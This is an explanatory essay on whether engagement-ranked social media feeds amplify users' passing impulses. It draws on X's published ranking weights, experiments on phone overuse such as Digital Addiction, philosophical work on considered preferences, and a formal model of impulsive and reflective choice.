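# Do recommendation algorithms reinforce users' transient psychological biases to maximise engagement and ad revenue?

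## The claim and how a feed is ranked

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all use one to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. Earlier social networks mostly offered a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. During the 2010s the large platforms moved to ranked feeds, where the order depends mainly on a prediction of what the user will click, watch or reply to. These recorded actions, along with likes and return visits, are called engagement.

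Critics of ranked feeds often argue that they exploit passing states of mind. Someone in a bad temper late at night replies to an infuriating post. The platform records the reply, and the next day's feed holds more posts of that sort, because replies keep people on the app and time on the app sells advertising. That story runs several claims together, and a reader could accept some of them while rejecting others:

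1. What people do in the moment often departs from their considered preference, meaning what they would want to see on reflection.
2. A system trained on engagement cannot tell the two apart.
3. Such a system therefore repeats and enlarges the passing tendency.
4. Neither the user nor the platform sees what the system is reinforcing.
5. Advertising revenue is the reason.

The passing tendency in part 3 is a transient bias, meaning a short-lived state, such as anger, low mood or craving, that pulls a person's choices away from their considered preference. Part 1 is about people and could be true without algorithms. Part 3 is a stronger claim than part 2, because a system might treat an impulse as a preference and still do little harm if the impulse fades before the next recommendation. Part 5 is about motive and could be false even if the other four are true.

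### How a platform builds a feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why platforms rank feeds by engagement. A company may want advertising income, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but these goals are little help when the software has to pick one of two videos for one person at one moment, because nobody can measure them at that scale. Companies use engagement as a proxy because they can see immediately whether a user responds to each post.

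A platform has too many posts to score each one while the user waits, so it first makes a fast, rough selection of candidates, which number a few hundred in Narayanan's general account. According to the notes accompanying X's public code, its candidates are mainly posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that a separate retrieval model selects. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one writer's AI-assisted reading of that code, puts X's pool at a few thousand posts per request.

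Next, a model predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. It essentially estimates how similar people responded to similar posts. Similarity here is based mostly on behaviour, so two users are alike if they have engaged with the same things. The inputs also include what De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call context, such as the time of day, the device and the user's recent activity. A mood that shows up in the last few minutes of scrolling can therefore affect the prediction, although no input is labelled "mood". Platforms employ psychologists, but Narayanan notes that their expertise goes into the interface and hardly at all into the ranking. The model only looks for patterns in behaviour, so parts 2 and 3 of the claim could be true without anybody deciding to target angry people.

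These predictions are also less impressive than their reputation suggests. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan thinks the models predict individual behaviour poorly but aggregate behaviour well.

The third step turns the predictions into one number per post, the ranking score. Usually this is a weighted sum:

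score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted chance that the user will respond to the post in a particular way, and each w is a weight that the company's staff set. Platforms differ in what they add up. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. Until 2012 it ranked by click-through, but it switched after misleading thumbnails had spread across the site. Facebook's 2018 formula, called "meaningful social interactions", combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares, then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster.

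The platform then sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step removes some of the posts that are too similar to each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 50 posts remain after these steps and about 35 are shown.

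The fifth step is to log what the user does. Most of the log is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the user doesn't intend as a rating, such as finishing a video, pausing on a post or swiping past. Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a survey answer, is much scarcer. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed watches because they had orders of magnitude more of these than of explicit feedback. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. He also thinks implicit feedback has a drawback, because a swipe or a pause tends to express a fast, automatic reaction rather than a judgement. His example is a user who lingers on an angry video, enjoys it, and regrets it afterwards.

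Finally, the logged responses become training data for the next version of the model, which closes the feedback loop. De Pasquale and colleagues write the user's side of the loop as two equations, given here in slightly simpler notation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ)  and  yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the person's internal state, r is what the platform recommends and y is what the person visibly does. The platform logs y but never observes x. In the first equation, recommendations can change x, which is a preference shift, while in the second they can change only y. A feed could fill up with angry posts through the second equation alone, without any change in the user's tastes.

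The log is also a skewed sample. People can respond only to posts they have seen, so the lack of a response to an unseen post carries no information, and they pay more attention to posts at the top. A model trained on the log without correction will tend to reinforce its earlier rankings. Engineers know about this and try to correct for it, but it is hard to tell from outside how well they succeed.

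### A worked example

Suppose a feed counts only likes, weighted 1, and replies, weighted 15 (all numbers here are invented). Post A is a friend's holiday photo, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a jab about politics, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply.

Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25

Post B: 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 0.65

Post B ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like Post A. For both posts, by far the most likely outcome is no response. The ranking doesn't depend on the weight being exactly 15. Post B trails by five percentage points on likes and leads by three on replies, so it wins whenever a reply weighs more than five-thirds as much as a like. Warm and furious replies add the same amount to the sum.

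### The weights X has published

X is the only large platform whose current weights are public. It released production ranking code with the weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) examines them, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same positive weights. The company has kept adjusting them. The most recent analysis, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by the X user Peter Mick, covers a release from after 24 November.

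| Predicted response | August 2026, from Antipov | After 24 November 2026, from Mick |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | not given |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Reply | 5 | 20 between mutual followers; otherwise not given |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
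| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, a reply weighed ten times as much as a like, compared with fifteen times in the invented example. With X's August numbers, Post A scores 0.10 and Post B 0.225, so the provocative post still ranks higher. The ratio was higher in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that the company's code that year gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, while the figures quoted at the time in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, imply 54 times. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, which probably explains the difference between the two figures. If an ordinary reply still weighs 5 today, the ratio has fallen to about seven.

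The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect, and these ratios don't show how much X values a reply. Soon after the August release, many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct them. The average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on a typical post the reports subtract less than half of what the likes add. The effect of replies on the feed also depends on their predicted probabilities, which the table does not include.

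The negative weights matter to the claim, despite their place at the bottom of the table, because they mean a user's objection to a post can outweigh the user's impulse to engage with it. At the August weights, the order of the two posts would flip if the model's estimate of the user's chance of pressing "not interested" were just 0.3 percentage points higher for Post B than for Post A. X has strengthened this mechanism four times since August, but it works only for users who press the button or who resemble users who do.

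According to Mick, X now also labels posts that fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank. Mick expects that the rule is live but cannot confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. A post that provokes replies without openly asking for them might well escape the label. In August, 404 Media reported on a study which found that X's feed learns what users hate and shows them more of it. LampLighter (2026) reposted the story as *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More*.

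The formula now also includes implicit feedback. When Twitter first published its weights, Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that he was pleased to find no term for time spent looking at a post, because such a term favours trashy posts that people cannot help staring at. The 2026 code has such a term, which adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. At the August weights, 12.5 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a 10% chance of a like, though scaling inside the model could change this.

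Published code has limits as evidence. Researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that X's January release was of little use for understanding the platform. The August release went much further. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told TechCrunch that outsiders can now run the ranker themselves, according to an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But outsiders still lack the users' data, so they cannot work out why a given person saw a given post. They also cannot check that X's servers run the published code.

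### From engagement to advertising income

Platforms place advertisements between posts, and advertisers pay for each showing or each click. In another invented example, a platform shows one advertisement for every ten posts and charges $5 per thousand showings. A user who scrolls past 200 posts a day sees 20 advertisements and brings in 10 cents. If better ranking keeps the same user scrolling for 240 posts, that rises to 12 cents, and the company gains the extra 2 cents a day from each of hundreds of millions of people. The company can also use the behavioural log to predict which advertisements a person is likely to act on.

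A reply earns the platform nothing directly. It adds revenue only if people who reply stay longer or come back more often, and they may not. Narayanan cites a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Advertisers also care what appears beside their advertisements. After ranking posts, X's software rearranges them so that advertisements appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands, so an enraging post can hold a user's attention and still be a poor place for an advertisement.

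### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use the weights to see what a platform adds up when it ranks a feed, but not how that feed affects people. Studies of those effects differ greatly in what they can establish.

A formal model is a set of equations like the pair above. A theorist can use one to prove that a system with certain features must confuse impulse with preference, or must amplify impulse, provided the model's assumptions hold. The proof does not establish whether they hold for actual TikTok users.

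In an audit of real feeds, researchers collect the posts that a platform shows to actual people, often through a browser extension, and compare them with a chronological feed or with what those people say they want. This gives good evidence of what ranking favours but weaker evidence of causes, because each feed already reflects its owner's past clicks. A sock-puppet audit avoids this problem by using automated accounts that follow a script, such as lingering on every sad video, and record what the platform recommends next. Because the researchers control the behaviour, they can trace changes in the recommendations to it. But automated accounts have no moods or considered preferences, so these audits cannot detect a change in a person.

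Only a randomised field experiment can show directly that a feed changes people. Researchers or the company randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the users afterwards. Narayanan points out that companies seldom run such tests for as long as six months, so the tests miss slow effects. He adds that if ranking changes a whole society, it changes the control group too, so the comparison shows no difference.

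Internal company documents can provide evidence on part 5 and the platform's half of part 4, because they can record what staff knew and why managers made their decisions. The main example is the set of files that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked. They show that Facebook at first weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and cut that to 1.5 times in 2020, after staff had noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. However, the files are only a selection of the company's documents, and few date from after the first half of 2020.

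## What counts as a transient bias

Without a definition, "transient bias" could cover almost any behaviour that a critic happens to dislike. A choice shows a transient bias when three conditions hold:

1. The person is in a state that would pass by itself within minutes, hours or at most a few days.
2. The state changes the choice. In another state, the person would have watched or replied to something else, or put the phone down.
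3. The change takes the choice further from the person's considered preference.

Someone who answers an infuriating post at midnight meets all three if their anger would have passed by morning, they would have scrolled past the same post at noon, and on reflection they would rather not have seen it. The limit of a few days is arbitrary. The claim depends on the state ending while the record of the behaviour stays in the platform's log.

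Several other things can look the same in that log:

| | Does it pass by itself? | Does it depart from the considered preference? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient bias | Yes | Yes | Replying in a temper |
| Stable taste | No | No | Watching chess videos for years |
| Stable cognitive bias | No | Often | Believing a claim because one's own side makes it |
| One-off need | Yes | No | Looking at prams to buy one as a gift |
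| Addiction | Usually not | Yes | Checking an app all day while trying to cut down |

The gift shopper does want to see prams. If the feed is still full of them three months later, the software has overestimated how long the interest would last, but it has not strengthened an impulse that the shopper would disown.

Addiction is harder to separate from transient bias. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, uses the economists' definition. That definition combines habit formation, where using something today raises demand for it tomorrow, with self-control problems, where people intend to cut down and then don't. Psychiatrists are more cautious, and their diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not recognise social media addiction. On either view, an addiction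 outlasts each craving, so a single craving can be a transient bias even though the addiction behind it is not.

Stable biases can also produce passing urges, as when someone with a lasting weakness for gossip feels an urge to read it. This complicates the claim that recommendation algorithms reinforce transient biases. A model may correctly predict that someone will click on gossip next week and still be a bad guide to what they want.

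### The psychology behind such lapses

Economists explain many lapses by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. In a lecture on the subject, Laibson (2018) wrote the value that a person sees in a course of action at time t as:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Each u is the pleasure or discomfort of one period. The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience, which builds up with the length of the wait. The factor β is below 1 and reduces the weight of all later periods by the same proportion. Laibson's example sets δ to 1 and β to ½, so every later period counts half as much as the present.

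Suppose that an hour of videos at midnight gives 6 units of pleasure and causes 8 units of tiredness the next day (these numbers are invented). On the morning before, both lie in the future, so the person halves both, values the hour at ½ × (6 − 8) = −1 and plans an early night. At midnight the pleasure is immediate, so they halve only the tiredness. The value rises to 6 − ½ × 8 = 2 and they watch, although they have learned nothing new about the videos. Some people anticipate this and restrict their later choices with what economists call a commitment device, such as leaving the phone in another room. People who don't anticipate it keep making the plan and breaking it.

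Present bias doesn't require strong emotion. A "hot" state, such as anger, fear or craving, temporarily changes what a person wants, and people in a hot state tend to underestimate how differently they will feel once they are calm, or "cold". Economists use a related term, projection bias, for choosing as if one's current tastes will last. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) cite a finding by Busse and colleagues that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. They wonder whether the buyers expect to drive the car more, or know they won't but choose as if they would.

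A third source of lapses is automatic choice. People who lack the time or motivation to deliberate rely on habit and intuition, and scrolling offers little reason to deliberate. One study compared two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed ranking learns from relatively automatic behaviour, while the "People You May Know" suggestions learn from friend requests, which people think about a little more. In India, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the feed ranked posts by friends of the other religion lower for both Hindu and Muslim users. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Such prejudice is also a stable bias, even if it shows mostly when people act quickly.

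The psychologist William Brady and colleagues have proposed that the way people learn from each other draws them to PRIME (prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional) content. Brady explained in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* why this bias once helped. Copying successful people was efficient, and attention to those who broke moral norms helped a community keep its members cooperating. Online, people can fake prestige, and a feed that ranks by engagement can contain far more moral and emotional content than anyone would meet offline. According to Neuroscience News' *Social Media Algorithms Distort Social Instincts and Fuel Misinformation*, a press release on the group's 2023 review, Brady attributes the problem to the combination of these instincts with software that companies built for engagement. He does not accuse the platforms of setting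 out to disrupt cooperation.

By the definition above, the PRIME biases are stable, because people's concern for their own group lasts. Only the outrage at a particular post is transient. The PRIME account therefore supports the idea that feeds exploit predictable weaknesses more than it supports the idea that they pick up passing moods. People would also endorse some of the attention they give to moral content, since many want to hear about wrongdoing. Brady says the research is in its infancy.

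### How large the lapses are

*Digital Addiction* (*American Economic Review*, 2022) contains the best experimental evidence. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomised two treatments independently of each other.

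The first treatment tested for habit formation. For three weeks, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the treated group still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day for the next three.

The second treatment tested for self-control problems. Phone Dashboard let this group set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. It blocked the app once someone reached the limit, and in most cases they could not override the block immediately. Setting limits was optional and the researchers offered no reward for it, but 89% of the group used the feature, and 78% still had binding limits in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for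 three weeks of access to the feature.

The headline estimate combines the two results. The authors treat the 22 minutes as a conservative measure of how much use self-control problems add directly. Habit formation multiplies this increase, because extra use today raises demand for use tomorrow. In a model with both effects, removing self-control problems reduced use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

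People vary widely around that average. Allcott and colleagues report in the 2026 brief that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% wanted no change in how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

The limits are more persuasive than a survey answer, because people kept them for weeks and gave up money for them. But the surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the authors expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The 31% also depends on modelling assumptions, such as a linear demand curve. The participants were not a representative sample, although reweighting them to resemble the population makes the estimate larger. If people did not want the extra time, cutting it should make them better off. The payments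 did raise an index of well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

The experiment is limited as evidence about feeds mainly because it measured time spent, not what people saw. The 31% figure is not the share of recommended posts that were unwanted. It also does not isolate the effect of ranking, since a chronological feed can keep people up at night too, and a web browser has no feed of its own.

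No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The 2026 brief still relies on the 2020 data, which predate much of the growth in short-form video and do not cover children. More recently, Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied a different setting, an American drama series of 80 one-minute episodes on a mobile platform. Viewers bought tokens to unlock episodes, and larger packages cost less per token, so the package a viewer chose suggests how much they meant to watch. Those who bought at least one package intended to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51.

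Of the viewers who had bought the smallest package, 69.3% paid for more at the next decision, and this share stayed about the same however far into the series they were. Viewers who bought a small package to try the series and found they liked it should have switched to the cheaper large packages fairly soon. The steady share therefore points towards temptation, although suspense could also play a part. The series ran in a fixed order, so no recommendation algorithm was choosing the next episode.

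Bao's model also estimates that each temptation lasts 4.7 minutes on average. Such a brief bias could still keep someone watching for most of an hour, because they always mean to stop soon but each new clip moves the stopping point. Suppose that the temptation covers the next two minutes and each clip lasts one minute. At the first clip, the viewer wants to watch clips one and two and then stop. At the second clip, they want to watch clips two and three. A two-hour film has less of this effect, because the viewer knows at the start that the urge will fade long before the end.

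If temptation fades that fast, a short wait should weaken it. Allcott and colleagues included a test of this in their experiment. Some participants who hit a limit could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. In June 2026 they were still comparing the groups.

Self-imposed limits do not always reduce use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the Techno Sapiens newsletter, describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent more time than people without one, unless the limit was very low. In one, the limit applied to browsing Pinterest during a five-minute task, which is very different from twelve weeks of ordinary phone use. Still, people can treat a limit as a target, so how much they cut down after setting one is an uncertain measure of how much they wanted to.

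### Why behaviour misstates preferences

Engagement ranking relies on an old assumption in economics, called revealed preference, that what people do shows what they want. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers who rely on this assumption confuse revealed preferences with normative preferences, which are what users rationally prefer. These are close to what this discussion calls considered preferences.

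Morewedge and colleagues give several examples of how people's behaviour can differ from what they want. One cause is habit. Most smokers want to quit, but a record of their purchases would suggest that they want cigarettes. Another is context. People save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of present income. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people like saving, and one trained on the second would infer the opposite. A third is conflict between "wants" and "shoulds". Morewedge and colleagues write that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow ones that the service recommends.

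Behaviour also depends on a person's state of mind. Someone may value news about the climate and the economy but have the energy only for sport after a day's work. This person doesn't clearly show a transient bias. Their tiredness passes and changes what they read, so the first two conditions hold, but on reflection they may be content to read about football on a weekday evening. It would still be wrong to conclude that they don't care about the climate.

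Morewedge and colleagues suggest that platforms combine several imperfect signals and observe behaviour over longer periods, rather than replace behavioural data with survey answers. People can usually report the result of an intuitive judgement, such as which plate of nachos is better, but often don't know how they reached it.

### Three hard cases

A grieving person might watch videos about loss every night for a month. Grief itself is not a transient bias, because it lasts longer than a few days. If the videos bring comfort and the person would choose them again in the morning, the case resembles the gift shopper's, because the need is real but will eventually end. Another grieving person might open the app each night in a surge of distress, watch for two hours, and wish every morning that they had slept. Each surge is a transient bias, even though it recurs nightly. The two people's logs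 could be identical. Asking them at noon would help only somewhat, because a bereaved person may have no time of day free of grief from which to judge. The answer could also change over the month, if videos that helped in the first week were making things worse by the fourth.

Someone who enjoys arguing with political opponents is an easier case. The anger lasts a few minutes, but if they look back on the arguments with pleasure and would gladly have them again, the third condition fails and their enjoyment is a stable taste. Other people may have good reason to object to the arguer, or to a feed that keeps supplying opponents, but their objection is about harm to others rather than transient bias.

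According to Brady's work, when feeds amplify extreme views, people come to believe that the two sides are further apart than they are. The person arguing may think their opponents are typical voters, and might lose interest if they learned otherwise. Still, it seems too strict to define their considered preference as the one they would have with better information. If only fully informed preferences counted, a critic could claim that hardly anyone wants what they watch.

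The third person hate-watches (watches videos by people they despise) and says they don't mind. This suggests that the habit doesn't violate a considered preference, but "I don't mind" is weaker than "I want this", and people can be wrong about their own habits. The control group in *Digital Addiction* repeatedly underestimated its future use, though only by about 4%. The person's response to a filter that removes the videos would be better evidence. If they happily switch it on, their first answer was probably careless. If they ignore it, or switch it off because they miss the videos, it is reasonable to take them at their word.

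### Whose standpoint counts

All three verdicts depend on giving the person's reflective view priority over their behaviour, and philosophers disagree about whether that view should take priority. The case for it usually starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for the things people want, and second-order desires, which are about what they want to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, apply this distinction to feeds. A reader who keeps clicking on celebrity clickbait may have a second-order desire to be less susceptible to it. Another user cares about a depressed friend but follows the friend's posts for the drama, and dislikes having this motive. In both cases, a system that optimises for engagement encourages the desire that the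 user rejects.

Schuster and Lazar also hold that people have moral duties about what they attend to, and that a feed can keep users from meeting those duties, whatever they prefer. This is a separate standard, because a person who is happy to neglect a friend may be doing wrong without showing a transient bias.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, treats second-order desires as part of who a person really is, even when they fail to govern what the person does. Brown gives six possible explanations for why a user might stop on a video for twelve seconds. For example, the user may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hate-watched it, or looked away because their spouse was talking. These explanations call for different recommendations, even though the watch time is the same.

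One reply is that stated wishes can describe who people would like to be. Someone who asks for more documentaries might be bored by a feed full of them. Brown accepts that the account is aspirational but does not see this as a flaw. However, some aspirations come from guilt or other people's expectations, and then behaviour can be the better guide. Brown mentions a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify had recommended series and playlists on that theme. Her behaviour may have revealed something she could not yet have reported in a survey, although Brown warns that users can easily misread why they are shown particular content.

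Asking people also does not guarantee that they reflect. According to Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, users face such constant requests for feedback that they can answer without thinking critically. People want several things from a feed at once, so it may be a simplification to speak of a single considered preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, notes that little is known about how users weigh one value against another.

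The other main reply is that overriding behaviour is paternalistic. If a platform hides content that a user clicks on because it believes the user would reject that content on reflection, it replaces the user's judgement with its own. Theorists can do the same when they build models. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one, and choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the actual ones. They acknowledge that the person could instead be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. The Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* adds the "skill issue" objection, that resisting temptation strengthens the will, so technology that tempts people also gives them practice.

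A company that silently re-ranks a feed for its users' own good can fairly be called paternalistic. That objection is much weaker when users choose the restriction, as the participants in *Digital Addiction* did when they set limits and gave up money to keep them. Setting those limits was also behaviour, so even someone who trusts only revealed preferences has to explain why people paid to block their own later choices. Ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because it favours what users want when they click over what they want at other times.

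None of this provides an agreed method for deciding what a user really wants. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems still lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. In practice, most researchers who want to know whether a feed departs from users' considered preferences have to ask the users, and accept that stated preferences are an imperfect measure.

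## Why engagement cannot separate an impulse from a preference

According to part 2 of the claim, a system trained on engagement cannot distinguish an impulse from a considered preference, because both produce the same engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, which they introduce with an example. A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. The bowl looks the same in both cases, so even a well-meaning host cannot tell from it what the guest wants.

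### A user with two systems

In the model, a person opens an app and goes through items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Two decision-makers share control of the person. System 2 is the reflective side, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. System 1 is the impulsive side and responds only to the item on the screen. The names come from psychology, but the model needs little more than this division. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

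- v is the value of an item, meaning the average benefit that system 2 gets from it while still interested.
- W is the outside option, meaning what the person would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere, for example asleep. Every item costs W, whether or not it is any good.
- q sets the span, or how long system 2's interest lasts. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and nothing else in that session has any value for it.
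- p is moreishness, the chance that an item triggers an automatic "one more" response in system 1.

System 1 is faster than system 2, so if an item triggers it, the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue, and the person leaves once system 2 is done. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time that system 1 will probably waste. The platform can count the items the person consumes, but it observes none of the four quantities.

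### How long a session lasts and what it is worth

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until system 2 would stop. In it, the person always consumes one item, then a second with probability q and a third with probability q², so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Both systems would continue during this part, so it doesn't matter which one is in control.

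The unwanted part begins when system 2 is done, but the person can leave only when an item fails to trigger system 1. With probability p, the last wanted item triggers it and the person consumes one unwanted item. With probability p² they consume at least two. The expected number is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p), and each of these items costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

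expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the person stays away and the session length is zero. The term p/(1 − p) appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so every unwanted item makes the session longer and the person worse off.

The table shows some invented feeds, all with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
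|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| More moreish | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Interest lasts longer | 1.4 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Interest lasts longer, items worth less | 1.3 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Very moreish | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Suppose the platform tests each of the three feeds that average 6 items per session against the starting point, which averages 5. If the platform assumes people do what they want, it would call all three an improvement, but one halves the user's utility, one raises it by a fifth and one lowers it by a tenth.

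A platform has the full distribution of session lengths, not just the average, which helps a little if one trusts the model. But total length is the sum of a wanted part, which depends on q, and an unwanted part, which depends on p, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. With v = 4, for example, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives the user a utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives 2. The value v is even harder to recover, because it does not affect session length as long as the person keeps opening the app.

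For short items, p has to be very high to produce much overuse. The drama viewers in Bao's study watched 23 minutes longer than they intended. If each one-minute episode counts as an item, this implies p is 23/24, or about 96%. This estimate is rough, because Bao used a different model and the series had a continuing plot.

### What happens when the platform maximises engagement

Suppose the platform can change only p, how moreish its feed is. The user is best off at p = 0, but raising p lengthens sessions, and the user keeps opening the app as long as their utility is above zero. The platform therefore has a reason to stop raising p only when the user is about to give up the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximising feed leaves the user with zero utility, no better off than if the app did not exist. In the example, this happens at p = 2/3, where sessions last 7 items.

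The company would be puzzled to see engagement rise with every change it makes, only for the user to abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles the familiar case of a very heavy user who announces they are deleting their account.

This result assumes that moreishness adds no value, but it often does. A funny presenter, for example, can make a science video harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.4 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. When p goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from 5 items to 6 and utility grows from 2 to 3, so the platform helps its user by chasing engagement. Past that point, the unwanted items reduce utility by more than the better content raises it. Sessions continue to grow until p reaches about 0.84 and the length about 10.4 items, when utility has fallen to zero. A platform would serve its user best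 by stopping at 6 items, but it couldn't identify that point from engagement figures alone.

With these numbers, engagement and utility rise together at first only if value (v) rises by more than 0.2 for each unit of moreishness (p). If v rises more slowly, the user is best off with no moreishness.

### Junk food and salad

A platform cannot set v, q and p directly. It can change observable features, such as the share of videos under thirty seconds or the amount of celebrity gossip, and each choice of features produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. If a platform mixes kinds of content, the feed's v, q and p are weighted averages of the values for each kind. For example, a feed that is half gossip with p = 0.6 and half science with p = 0.1 has p = 0.35.

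The shape of this set determines whether maximising engagement hurts users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to junk food, which people overeat because it is moreish, and other content to salad, where a host can safely refill the bowl. They prove that if the engagement-maximising feed differs from the one that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and lower value. The second case involves no impulse. In their example, someone is looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve the problem in a few minutes, but a series of confusing ones would keep the person watching for longer and help them less.

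They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, a platform that maximises engagement does nearly as well for users as one that could observe their utility. For example, suppose that p is never above 0.05, every v is within 0.02 of 1.4, and the best possible feed holds the user for 5 items. The engagement-maximising feed then gives the user at most about 0.27 less utility than the best possible feed, which gives around 2. So the model does not show that engagement is always a bad guide to users' utility. Whether it is a good guide on TikTok or YouTube is an empirical question that the theorems cannot answer.

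### What the model does and does not establish

The platform in the model aims to maximise its users' utility, and chooses long sessions only because it takes them as a sign of satisfaction. The formulas do not include advertising income. Even an altruistic browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed for the user's benefit would have to favour whatever the user engages with most, if it had only the user's behaviour to learn from. Part 2 can therefore be true even if part 5, which blames advertising, is false. Kleinberg and colleagues do not deny that profit matters, but they argue that anyone who wants to regulate profit-seeking platforms first needs a model of user behaviour.

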